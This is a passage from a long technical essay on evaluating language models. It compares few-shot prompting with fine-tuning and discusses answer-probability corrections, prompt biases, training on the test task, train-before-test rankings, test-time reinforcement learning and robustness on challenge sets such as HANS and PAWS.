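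Their correction divides the probability of each answer after the full question by its probability after a short, uninformative phrase. For "The bar closed because", the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3am", and the short phrase is "because". GPT-3 gave the first option the higher probability, but the full question raised the probability of the second by a larger factor, so the second option, which is correct, had the higher corrected score.

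The correction can change a score substantially. In zero-shot tests on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 33.2% when the researchers compared raw probabilities and 58.0% when they applied the correction to the same model and questions. In a smaller test with four examples in the prompt, the correction helped in most cases, but raw probabilities worked better for two model sizes on a set of film reviews.

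Correcting for how common an answer is does not always help. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the correction lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of the correct answers were stock phrases, such as one about ocean water evaporating and condensing, so the correction removed a cue to the right answer.

HellaSwag contains a similar cue. The largest GPT-3 chose the right ending 43.5% of the time without being given any of the story or instructions, compared with 25% for guessing among four endings. An earlier language model had written the wrong endings, which Holtzman and colleagues described as on-topic but intrinsically strange. GPT-3 could detect this strangeness from its training on ordinary text, without any training on HellaSwag. This is a problem for Finnveden's argument that heuristics that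 work on many tasks will also work on new ones. A preference for natural-sounding text would help on every benchmark with clumsy machine-written wrong answers, but not in practical cases where all the options sound natural.

Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between wordings explained the gains from their correction. They used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, and reversed each item so that the model scored the same sentence after each possible answer. In one item, the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3am so". Since the scored sentence was always the same, its wording could not favour one option. Changing "3am" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format, but the score in the reversed format stayed at about −12.

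The overall results are less clear. Across eight model sizes, comparing raw probabilities gave higher accuracy on the reversed items than on the originals in four cases, the same in one and lower in three. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy was 85.2% on the original items, 83.6% on the reversed ones and 89.2% on the original items with the correction. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason uncorrected scores were low, and suggested that the reversed sentences were less natural. That may be true, but the averages support their explanation less strongly than the individual examples do.

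*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition cannot change the model's choice if the total probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "Yes" has 55% and "No" has 40%, the other 5% could not close the 15-point gap even if all of it belonged to "No". Examples in a prompt usually show the model which labels to use, so competition probably matters less in few-shot tests than in zero-shot ones. Differences in how common the listed labels are can still affect few-shot scores.

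### Biases that come from the prompt

The prompt can also make one answer more likely, whatever the test item is. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, as well as words that were common in its pretraining data.

The order of the examples had an especially large effect. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. With the same four reviews in different orders, its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. When a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. The researchers noted that the order of training examples usually gets little attention in fine-tuning.

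When the model answered factual questions with four examples in the prompt, about half of its answers also repeated an answer from one of the examples, although repeating was correct only about a quarter of the time. Copying a recent word often helps predict ordinary text, where names and topics recur, but it produces errors in a list of unrelated questions.

Zhao and colleagues corrected all three biases at once. They replaced the test item with a meaningless string such as "N/A" and measured the probability of each label. In one prompt with a negative and a positive review, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. They then divided each label's probability on a real item by its probability on the meaningless one. If a real review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.55/0.618 ≈ 0.89 and 0.45/0.382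 ≈ 1.18, so the answer changes to "Negative".

This method is similar to Holtzman and colleagues' correction, but it keeps the examples in the prompt and so also measures the bias they introduce. It raised the four-example accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61.0% to 85.9% on AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics. On RTE, the small inference dataset, it raised four-example accuracy only from 58.7% to 60.4%, and it slightly lowered eight-example accuracy. A general preference for one label therefore explains little of GPT-3's difficulty with inference.

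The two corrections support part of Michael's argument, because they show that an uncorrected few-shot score depends heavily on the language-modelling objective and on details of the prompt. But where a simple correction produced a large gain, the original score underestimated the model by missing information it had about the right answer. The correction recovered some of the loss without training the model on the task.

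### Locating a task learned in pretraining

Michael described GPT-3 as making sense of a prompt by "implicitly assigning some kind of generative process to it". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical theory along these lines, in which each pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines how its words follow one another. In short online biographies, for example, a nationality and then an occupation tend to follow a person's name. To predict a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the earlier sentences.

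A few-shot prompt makes use of the same ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers that names lead to nationalities and predicts "Polish". Formally, it averages its predictions over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

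With more examples, the average shifts towards the concept that explains them best, and in this way the model selects a task.

Tasks that are rare in the pretraining data are harder to select, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two concepts could explain a prompt. The wrong one is 1,000 times as common in the pretraining data, but each example is twice as probable under the right one. After *n* examples, the odds in favour of the right concept are 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 1,000. They become favourable at ten examples and reach about 66 to 1 at sixteen. If the wrong concept is a million times as common, the odds after sixteen examples are still about 15 to 1 against the right one.

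Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows. A prompt differs from ordinary text, since a biography rarely moves from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than this difference obscures. They also proved that the error falls as the examples get longer, so the text of the examples can help identify a task along with the labels.

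The proof assumes that the task's concept is among those that generated the pretraining data, and that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly. If the concept has zero probability before the prompt, no number of examples can raise it. This fits Michael's view, but because the proof assumes the concept was in the pretraining data, it cannot show that real models are unable to learn new tasks from a prompt.

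Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models trained on artificial text. The models became more accurate when given more and longer examples, and their in-context learning depended heavily on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger models did better than smaller ones even when both predicted the pretraining text equally well, which the theory does not explain.

Later research suggests that transformers, the type of network used in GPT-3, can do more than retrieve a familiar task, at least in simplified settings. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that behaved like Bayesian predictors and also generalised to kinds of functions absent from their pretraining. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that large language models are not strictly Bayesian learners. When the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner that generates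 further examples from its own predictions should not expect those predictions to drift in either direction. Language models violated this condition. Pretraining may still determine which tasks are easy to select from a prompt, even if models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly when selecting them.

### Few-shot scores that depend on many examples

If the prompt has to steer the model towards the right task, a researcher with many labelled examples can find a better prompt by testing several on them. Perez and colleagues called this common practice tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher chooses the prompt using only the few examples available to the model.

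To measure the difference, the researchers tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion weights, on 41 kinds of factual relation, such as a person's birthplace. Each relation had up to 16 prompt wordings, with an average of 12, and the models received five examples. One way the researchers chose a wording was cross-validation. For each wording, they put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability of the correct answer to the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every example. They then kept the wording with the best average result.

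Prompts chosen this way were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best prompt, which a researcher could identify only with many more labelled examples. They closed 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In most of the models, the prompt it chose had about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, concluded from the same results that typical few-shot scores on this task were about 3 to 5 points too high.

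Researchers tune a prompt by searching for wording that gives high accuracy on labelled examples, much as fine-tuning searches for weights that do. The search is much smaller, but the labels still influence the final system, so its score is partly a result of training. If a prompt contains five examples and the researcher used 1,000 others to choose it, the system has benefited from 1,005 labelled examples. Perez and colleagues therefore argued that the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on all 1,005.

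This weakens Finnveden's criterion of success with at most 100 examples, because the 100 must include the examples used to choose the prompt. But choosing one of sixteen wordings conveys at most four bits of information about the labelled data, so the gain probably comes less from shortcuts than from finding a wording that steers the model towards the right task, as in Xie and colleagues' theory.

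The distinction becomes less useful when researchers have more freedom to adjust the prompt. Shah also described a method by Brian Lester and colleagues that keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn the numerical representation of, say, 50 invented words at the start of a prompt. In models with about 10 billion weights, this worked roughly as well as fine-tuning the whole model. A prompt learned this way from thousands of examples could contain far more than four bits of information about a dataset, including its shortcuts.

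### Finnveden's rejoinder and Michael's answer

Finnveden could accept that few-shot answers rest on regularities shared with ordinary text. He replied that if those regularities were enough for a model to do really well on every benchmark, he would also expect them to be enough for any other language task of comparable difficulty. Different people had built dozens of benchmarks for different reasons, so it would be strange if the overlap between ordinary text and useful tasks covered all of those benchmarks but did not extend to other tasks.

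He also rejected the idea that language modelling puts a ceiling on performance. Because people wrote the text, he argued, a model with unlimited training would perfectly imitate the average person in its training data and could do every task as well as that person. He thought the only remaining questions were practical ones about how quickly prediction improves with larger models and more data, and which tasks a model masters first.

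Michael agreed that few-shot solutions should be much more general than fine-tuned ones, but he disputed that found text contains the average person in the required sense. The case would be different if the text recorded people in rooms doing random tasks, with a few examples of each. Found text comes from a huge variety of other activities, and a model learns to imitate those. Unusual situations appear so rarely that learning to handle them may barely improve its predictions.

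This is plausible because a distinction that rarely matters in ordinary text has little effect on a model's average training error. Suppose a distinction matters once in every 100 million tokens, and learning it would reduce the error on that token by 2. The average error would fall by 0.00000002. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would include about 3,000 such cases, more than the whole RTE training set, so a large enough model might still learn the distinction. One that mattered only a few times in the entire corpus would be much harder to learn. Researchers could deliberately add more of these cases, but Michael said that this would be training on a large, controlled collection of tasks rather than language modelling.

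Michael also doubted that success on every benchmark would show as much as Finnveden supposed. Benchmark labels often come from annotators who work alone, lack the context they would have in a real job, and disagree about difficult items. A model can match their average score by guessing reasonably on those items, without handling them as carefully as a person with something at stake would. His example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences labeled with their grammatical structure. Programs eventually made fewer errors on it than the estimated number of errors in its labels, but this did not solve the problem of using grammar to understand language.

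For the same reason, Finnveden and Michael disagreed about how well models would do in ordinary work. Finnveden suspected that 90% accuracy on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in everyday interactions, because benchmark makers look for difficult and ambiguous items. Michael thought most question-answering and reading datasets were probably easier than real use. Neither had measurements to support his view. Finnveden still considered the date when models mastered benchmarks from fewer than 100 examples important evidence about AI progress. Learning that they would do this on dozens of benchmarks in 2022 instead of 2032 would change his expectations considerably.

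Finnveden's reply is strongest for new tasks that are about as common in ordinary text as the benchmark tasks. People tend to build benchmarks around familiar activities, such as answering questions and summarising what follows from a passage, so success on many of them may not extend to tasks that people rarely write about. If Michael is right, few-shot accuracy should fall as a task or its answers become rarer in the pretraining data, even when people find the items no harder.

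## The view that models should be fine-tuned alike before they are compared

Finnveden and Michael made their arguments about GPT-3, which was trained mostly on text written for other purposes, and that text resembled benchmark tasks only by chance. Developers of later models have often deliberately added material that resembles benchmark tasks, in different amounts. If a researcher gives two such models the same five examples in a prompt, one may already have been trained extensively on the task and the other hardly at all.

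Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, therefore recommended fine-tuning every model on the same task examples before testing any of them. Brown and colleagues preferred prompting because they thought fine-tuned scores exaggerate a model's ability, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think prompted scores mislead when the aim is to compare models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommended the same preparation for every model because they doubted that anyone could detect or prevent training for benchmarks. They compared the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

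### Training on the test task

A model trains on the test task when its training data resembles a benchmark's task or format but does not contain the benchmark's items. This differs from contamination because a model can become good at multiple-choice questions without having seen any of the questions on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

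Developers' own technical reports describe several ways of preparing models for benchmark tasks during pretraining. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of text and used benchmark results to choose between them. This last practice is less direct, but it can favour text that resembles benchmark tasks even if nobody meant to include any.

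### Older and newer models at equal compute

Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not count the task examples in it. They looked for indirect evidence in 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned for instructions or chat. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights, and the newest dated from June 2024. The researchers split the models by date at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. Moving the split by a few months did not change the findings.

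The models were tested on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has multi-step school math problems. Every prompt contained five worked examples, so the results are few-shot scores.

Newer models may score higher simply because they had more training. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations its training took, as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens comes to about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so the two are close in compute although one is almost nine times the size of the other. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

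*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*<sub>e</sub>) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. A model does no better than random guessing until its compute passes the threshold *c*<sub>e</sub>, after which accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate a newer model is than an older one with the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

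Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of the newer models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, some of them from chance level, while the newer models had improved comparatively little. One would expect this if the newer models had already received most of this kind of training.

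Accuracy still rose with compute after fine-tuning, so the models did not become equal by all reaching the top of the scale. The equation accounted for 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores. The fine-tuning settings did not favour older models either. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each newer model but not for the older ones, the gap on MMLU moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

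### Recreating the advantage

In a stronger test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger older models on the task data for a single pass, then compared the copies with the originals. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gains are slightly larger than the newer models' advantage, which is consistent with only some of the newer models having been trained on task data. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

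This experiment shows that task training can give a model an advantage about as large as that of the newer models, and that shared fine-tuning can remove it. It cannot prove that the newer models gained their advantage in the same way, since fine-tuning after pretraining might have different effects from similar material during pretraining. The argument also assumes that the benefit of task training levels off, so that a model with a head start gains little more from the shared data. This assumption has some support, since the older models caught up.

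The GSM8K result can be read another way, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches models some mathematics as well as the answer format. Equal scores after so much training show that task data can close the gap between the older and newer models. They do not show that the older models could already solve the problems and only needed to learn how to present a solution.

### The same questions as multiple choice

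The evidence about format is clearer for multiple-choice questions. Researchers usually score HellaSwag and ARC by comparing the probabilities a model gives each answer's text, as Holtzman and colleagues did with GPT-3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this cloze evaluation. An MMLU prompt instead labels the four answers A to D, and the model has to produce a letter, so it doesn't matter how common an answer's wording is. But the model has to connect each letter with its answer, which ordinary text seldom requires, and smaller models tend strongly to choose "A" whatever the question.

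With cloze evaluation, newer and older models of equal compute did about equally well on HellaSwag and on the harder part of ARC. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, and newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all the models on the MMLU practice questions closed both gaps. When the researchers scored MMLU by cloze evaluation, the newer models' lead on it fell to less than one point.

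| Comparison at equal compute | Lead before shared fine-tuning (points) | Size of gap afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned over original older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned over original older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer over older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
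| Newer over older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, not because they know more. Memorised test items are a less likely explanation, since the newer models led on ARC and HellaSwag only in a format those benchmarks do not normally use.

A model that is skilled at multiple choice will pick the right letter on any well-made test if it knows the answer, so the skill is not a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails once an accidental pattern is gone. But the skill is much narrower than the knowledge MMLU is supposed to measure, and a prompted score depends on both.

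The mixture can change which model looks best. In a longer version of the paper from 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported that shared fine-tuning moved the 56 models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. The Pythia models, which were trained on text that probably contains little task material, did no better than chance on either benchmark when prompted. After shared fine-tuning, they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models of equal compute.

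This also matters for forecasts like Finnveden's. Among older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about 5.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, roughly 23 times less compute. A forecaster with only the prompted scores of small models would have seen a flat line at 25%.

### Agreement between rankings

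If unequal practice distorts prompted scores, it should also make benchmarks disagree about which models are better, because a model may have practised for one benchmark and not another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including MNLI, RTE, QQP and HellaSwag. The models came from six families, had at most 14 billion weights and were released before 2025. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, a procedure they call train-before-test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

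They measure agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs in which both benchmarks rank the same model higher, minus the share in which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 when the models were tested as they were, with no examples in the prompt, and 0.76 with train-before-test. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs, and on average two benchmarks ranked roughly 440 of these pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 220 afterwards. The change was largest for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

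Five examples in the prompt helped much less, raising the average only to 0.61. This result fits Zhang and colleagues' view that prompting is a weaker form of the same preparation. A few examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they don't make up for the thousands of examples another model was trained on.

However, much of the agreement comes from differences in model size. Any reasonable benchmark will rank a model with 14 billion weights above one with 70 million, and such pairs raise τ. Among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, τ was only 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.28 afterwards. At 0.28, two benchmarks still disagree on how to order 36% of pairs. Among models with 9 to 10 billion weights, τ rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Train-before-test improved agreement in every size group, but someone choosing between two models of similar size would still find that benchmarks disagree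 on which is better.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores across models and benchmarks before fine-tuning, and 86% afterwards. Models with more pretraining compute tended to rank higher on this factor. The researchers suggest that the other factors in prompted scores, which earlier work had interpreted as separate abilities such as reasoning or coding, may partly reflect differences in what the models had been trained on.

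### Shared fine-tuning and shared shortcuts

An obvious objection is that if fine-tuning on a narrow dataset teaches a model that dataset's shortcuts, fine-tuning 61 models on it gives all of them the chance to learn them. The problem did not end with the models of 2018 and 2019. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) still describes accidental patterns in fine-tuning data as a common threat to how well language models generalise.

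Models fine-tuned on the same examples can still differ in how much they use a shortcut. Suppose that a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of a benchmark's items. After fine-tuning, model A uses it on half of the items and gets all the others right, so it scores 95%. Model B uses it on a fifth of the items and gets 95% of the others right, so it scores 94%. On a challenge set where the shortcut always fails, A would score 50% and B 76%. The benchmark ranks A above B, which is the wrong order for anyone who cares about the task itself.

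The objection applies more strongly to the study by Zhang and colleagues, which prepared models with each benchmark's own training set. This is the situation that worried Brown and colleagues. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared models for MMLU with questions from other benchmarks, from which a model could hardly learn the quirks of MMLU's questions.

Zhang and colleagues reply that train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation, and that the purpose is to rank models fairly. They do not claim that a model's score after fine-tuning shows how well it would do on other tasks without further training. In an earlier abstract, they recommended train-before-test as a default part of benchmarking, but in the published paper they present it as a complement to testing models as they are. Potential is arguably the right thing to measure for a company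 that intends to fine-tune whichever model it chooses.

The researchers also have some evidence that the rankings are not merely a product of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the models, they ranked them by how well each predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Agreement was weaker among instruction-tuned models, at 0.51. The researchers expected this because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores.

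The result for base models shows that something present before fine-tuning largely determines how models rank afterwards, but it may not be skill at the tasks. A better language model may also be better at finding cues, as BERT was than the simpler models in Niven and Kao's experiments. Rankings could then agree across 24 benchmarks even if shortcuts contributed a good deal to each score.

A challenge set would help to settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues left out an English version of PAWS, the paraphrase set with swapped words, because its ranking of the models without fine-tuning ran opposite to the rankings on 23 of the other 24 benchmarks. They attributed this to an unusual prompt in the testing software. They may well be right, but without PAWS the study doesn't test whether the models that rank highest after fine-tuning also rely least on shortcuts. The 24 benchmarks include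 ANLI, whose items were written to fool trained models, but the models were fine-tuned on ANLI's own examples before they were tested on it.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, accepted the case for preparing models equally but criticised fine-tuning's dependence on a training set. They fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. This test used only one model, so it shows that fine-tuned scores are unstable but not that rankings are. Rankings would stay the same if a poor dataset lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

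Suitable training data may also be missing. AIME, a widely used set of competition problems, has no official training set, and the practice questions for MMLU are mostly reading comprehension, although MMLU tests knowledge. For a medical benchmark, researchers would have to pay clinicians to label new cases.

Wang and Heckel's alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, uses the test questions themselves but not their answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's own responses and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The method has two steps:

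1. The model repeatedly answers one question whose answer is known, and correct responses earn a reward. This teaches it the format.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each test question. The program takes the commonest final answer as correct and rewards the responses that reached it.

Suppose 18 of the 32 responses to a problem end in "12" and the rest end in other numbers. The second step makes the model more likely to answer "12", whether or not that is correct. The training therefore makes a model more consistent and raises its accuracy on questions where its most common answer was already correct.

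The method made model rankings on different benchmarks more similar, as fine-tuning had. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice set of mathematics problems, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the single labelled question altered accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. Wang and Heckel contrast this with the 16% for fine-tuning, but swapping one example is a much smaller change than swapping a whole dataset, so the comparison favours their method. The method was also faster than fine-tuning. With a small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

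Developers have trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B further to reason about mathematics. According to the original publications, these versions scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to the base model and all of these versions, the gap nearly vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead. Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

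The scores before alignment came from other researchers' publications and those after it from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so differences in testing may account for part of the change, though probably not most of it. On MATH500, a base version of Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a version with reasoning training went from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap closed by about 44 points, 40 of which came from the base model's improvement. The base model reached 40% after seeing one labelled answer, so its earlier score of 0.6% clearly understated its ability.

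Direct testing underestimated models outside mathematics too. In a benchmark of hospital cases, a model must diagnose the patient from the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before alignment, worse than guessing, and 42.3% after. MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%.

On the hospital cases, Wang and Heckel also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by majority vote alone, without the labelled question. It learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. Majority voting rewards answers that match the most common one, so a model that always gives the same answer receives the full reward. For MathQA, the researchers changed the order of the options in the labelled question to stop models from settling on one letter.

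A subtler shortcut might go unnoticed. If a model already tends to use the word-overlap rule, most of its responses to a HANS item will follow that rule, and the vote will reinforce it. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training models on half of MATH500 and testing them on the other half, and accuracy was nearly the same on both. This rules out memorisation of individual questions, but not a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark, because both halves would contain the same accidental patterns. The voting method is also unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where agreement between responses is a poor sign that they are correct.

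### Prompted models that have already practised

For GPT-3, the number of examples in the prompt shows roughly how many examples of the task it was deliberately given. A recent model may get five examples in the prompt after training on hundreds of thousands more. The leads of 7.3 and 19.1 points that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured were differences in few-shot scores between models given the same prompts.

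Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that many influential instruction datasets contain training examples from benchmarks or derive partly from them. If these include MNLI's training pairs, a model can learn the word-overlap rule from them even if the researcher who later tests it does no fine-tuning and the model has seen no test items. This undermines Finnveden's premise that a few-shot model has had too few examples to learn heuristics that work on only one benchmark.

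The skill that newer models had acquired by 2024 seems to have been broader than that, since it raised scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. This partly fits Finnveden's expectation that few-shot models use heuristics that serve many tasks. But the advantage disappeared when the same questions came in another format, so it would poorly predict performance on new tasks that don't look like multiple-choice tests.

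Michael's account also needs amending because developers now deliberately add task material to the training data, so the overlap between tasks and training text is partly intentional. An experiment that compares prompting with fine-tuning is therefore easiest to interpret if it uses a model trained before this became common, or one such as Pythia, whose pretraining text came from a known collection.

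## Does fine-tuning learn more shortcuts than prompting when the model and the examples are the same?

In 2022, researchers began testing fine-tuning and prompting on the same challenge sets. Prompting did better, but the prompted models were much larger than the fine-tuned ones. Later experiments used the same model and the same number of examples for both methods. Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting or better on sentence pairs, but prompting still mostly did better on tests that require drawing conclusions from new facts.

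### A large prompted model against small fine-tuned ones

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) prompted code-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, with sixteen examples from MNLI or QQP. They compared it with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, each with about 350 million weights and fine-tuned on a full training set.

| Test set | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
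|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-domain) | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS (challenge set) | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| QQP (in-domain) | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS (challenge set) | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

Si and colleagues mainly compared how far each model's accuracy fell between the two kinds of test. GPT-3's accuracy fell only 2.3 points from MNLI to HANS, while RoBERTa's fell 12, and they concluded that prompting GPT-3 can be more robust than fine-tuning smaller models. But RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on HANS, and GPT-3's gap was small mostly because it did worse on MNLI. The PAWS result is more impressive, although a model that always answers "different" would score about 72% on PAWS.

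Their cleanest comparison used yes-or-no questions about a passage. Experts had edited the questions just enough to change the answers. RoBERTa and GPT-3 were almost equally accurate on the original questions (86.1% and 85.5%), but RoBERTa scored 71.1% on the edited ones and GPT-3 scored 80.0%. A lower starting point therefore can't explain RoBERTa's lower score on the edited questions.

GPT-3 also used shortcuts. On HANS items where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, it was right 97% of the time when the item tested plain word overlap, 54% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of the premise's words, and 42% when it was a complete grammatical unit of the premise. Where the hypothesis did follow, GPT-3 scored between 84% and 88% on all three types of item. It is very unlikely to have learned these habits from sixteen MNLI examples, and Si and colleagues thought the shortcuts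 most likely came from pretraining.

The same study has some evidence that GPT-3's robustness did not come from prompting. An older version with 175 billion weights, text-davinci-001, also received sixteen QQP examples and scored 42.4% on PAWS, barely above fine-tuned BERT. A version with 6.7 billion weights scored 32.1%. All three versions were prompted the same way, so the difference between 42.4% and 73.7% must come from the models.

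### Effective robustness

Models that do better in-domain usually do better out-of-domain too, which makes a simple gap hard to interpret. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) accounted for this by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-domain score exceeds the score predicted from its in-domain performance.

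To get the prediction, the researchers plotted out-of-domain against in-domain scores for fully fine-tuned models and fitted a trend. They first converted each score *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the relation is then close to a straight line. If β(*x*) is the out-of-domain score that the trend predicts for an in-domain score of *x*, then

effective robustness = out-of-domain score − β(in-domain score)

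Suppose the trend lowers every logit by 1.2. A fine-tuned model that scores 80 in-domain should score about 55 out of domain, and one that scores 90 should score about 73. A prompted model with scores of 80 and 62 has an effective robustness of 7 points. The fine-tuned model with 90 and 73 has an effective robustness of zero, but it is more accurate on both tests. Effective robustness measures how well an in-domain score carries over, and a user who only wants the most accurate model might prefer the less robust one.

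Awadalla and colleagues collected results for more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion weights. The in-domain test was SQuAD, and the other fifteen datasets had questions about news stories, Amazon reviews, film plots, medical articles and other texts. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

Prompted models were well above the trend for fine-tuned ones. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD but did about equally well on the other datasets, as we would expect from Finnveden's argument. But on SearchQA, which has quiz-show questions with passages from a web search, only the largest prompted models were more robust than fine-tuned ones.

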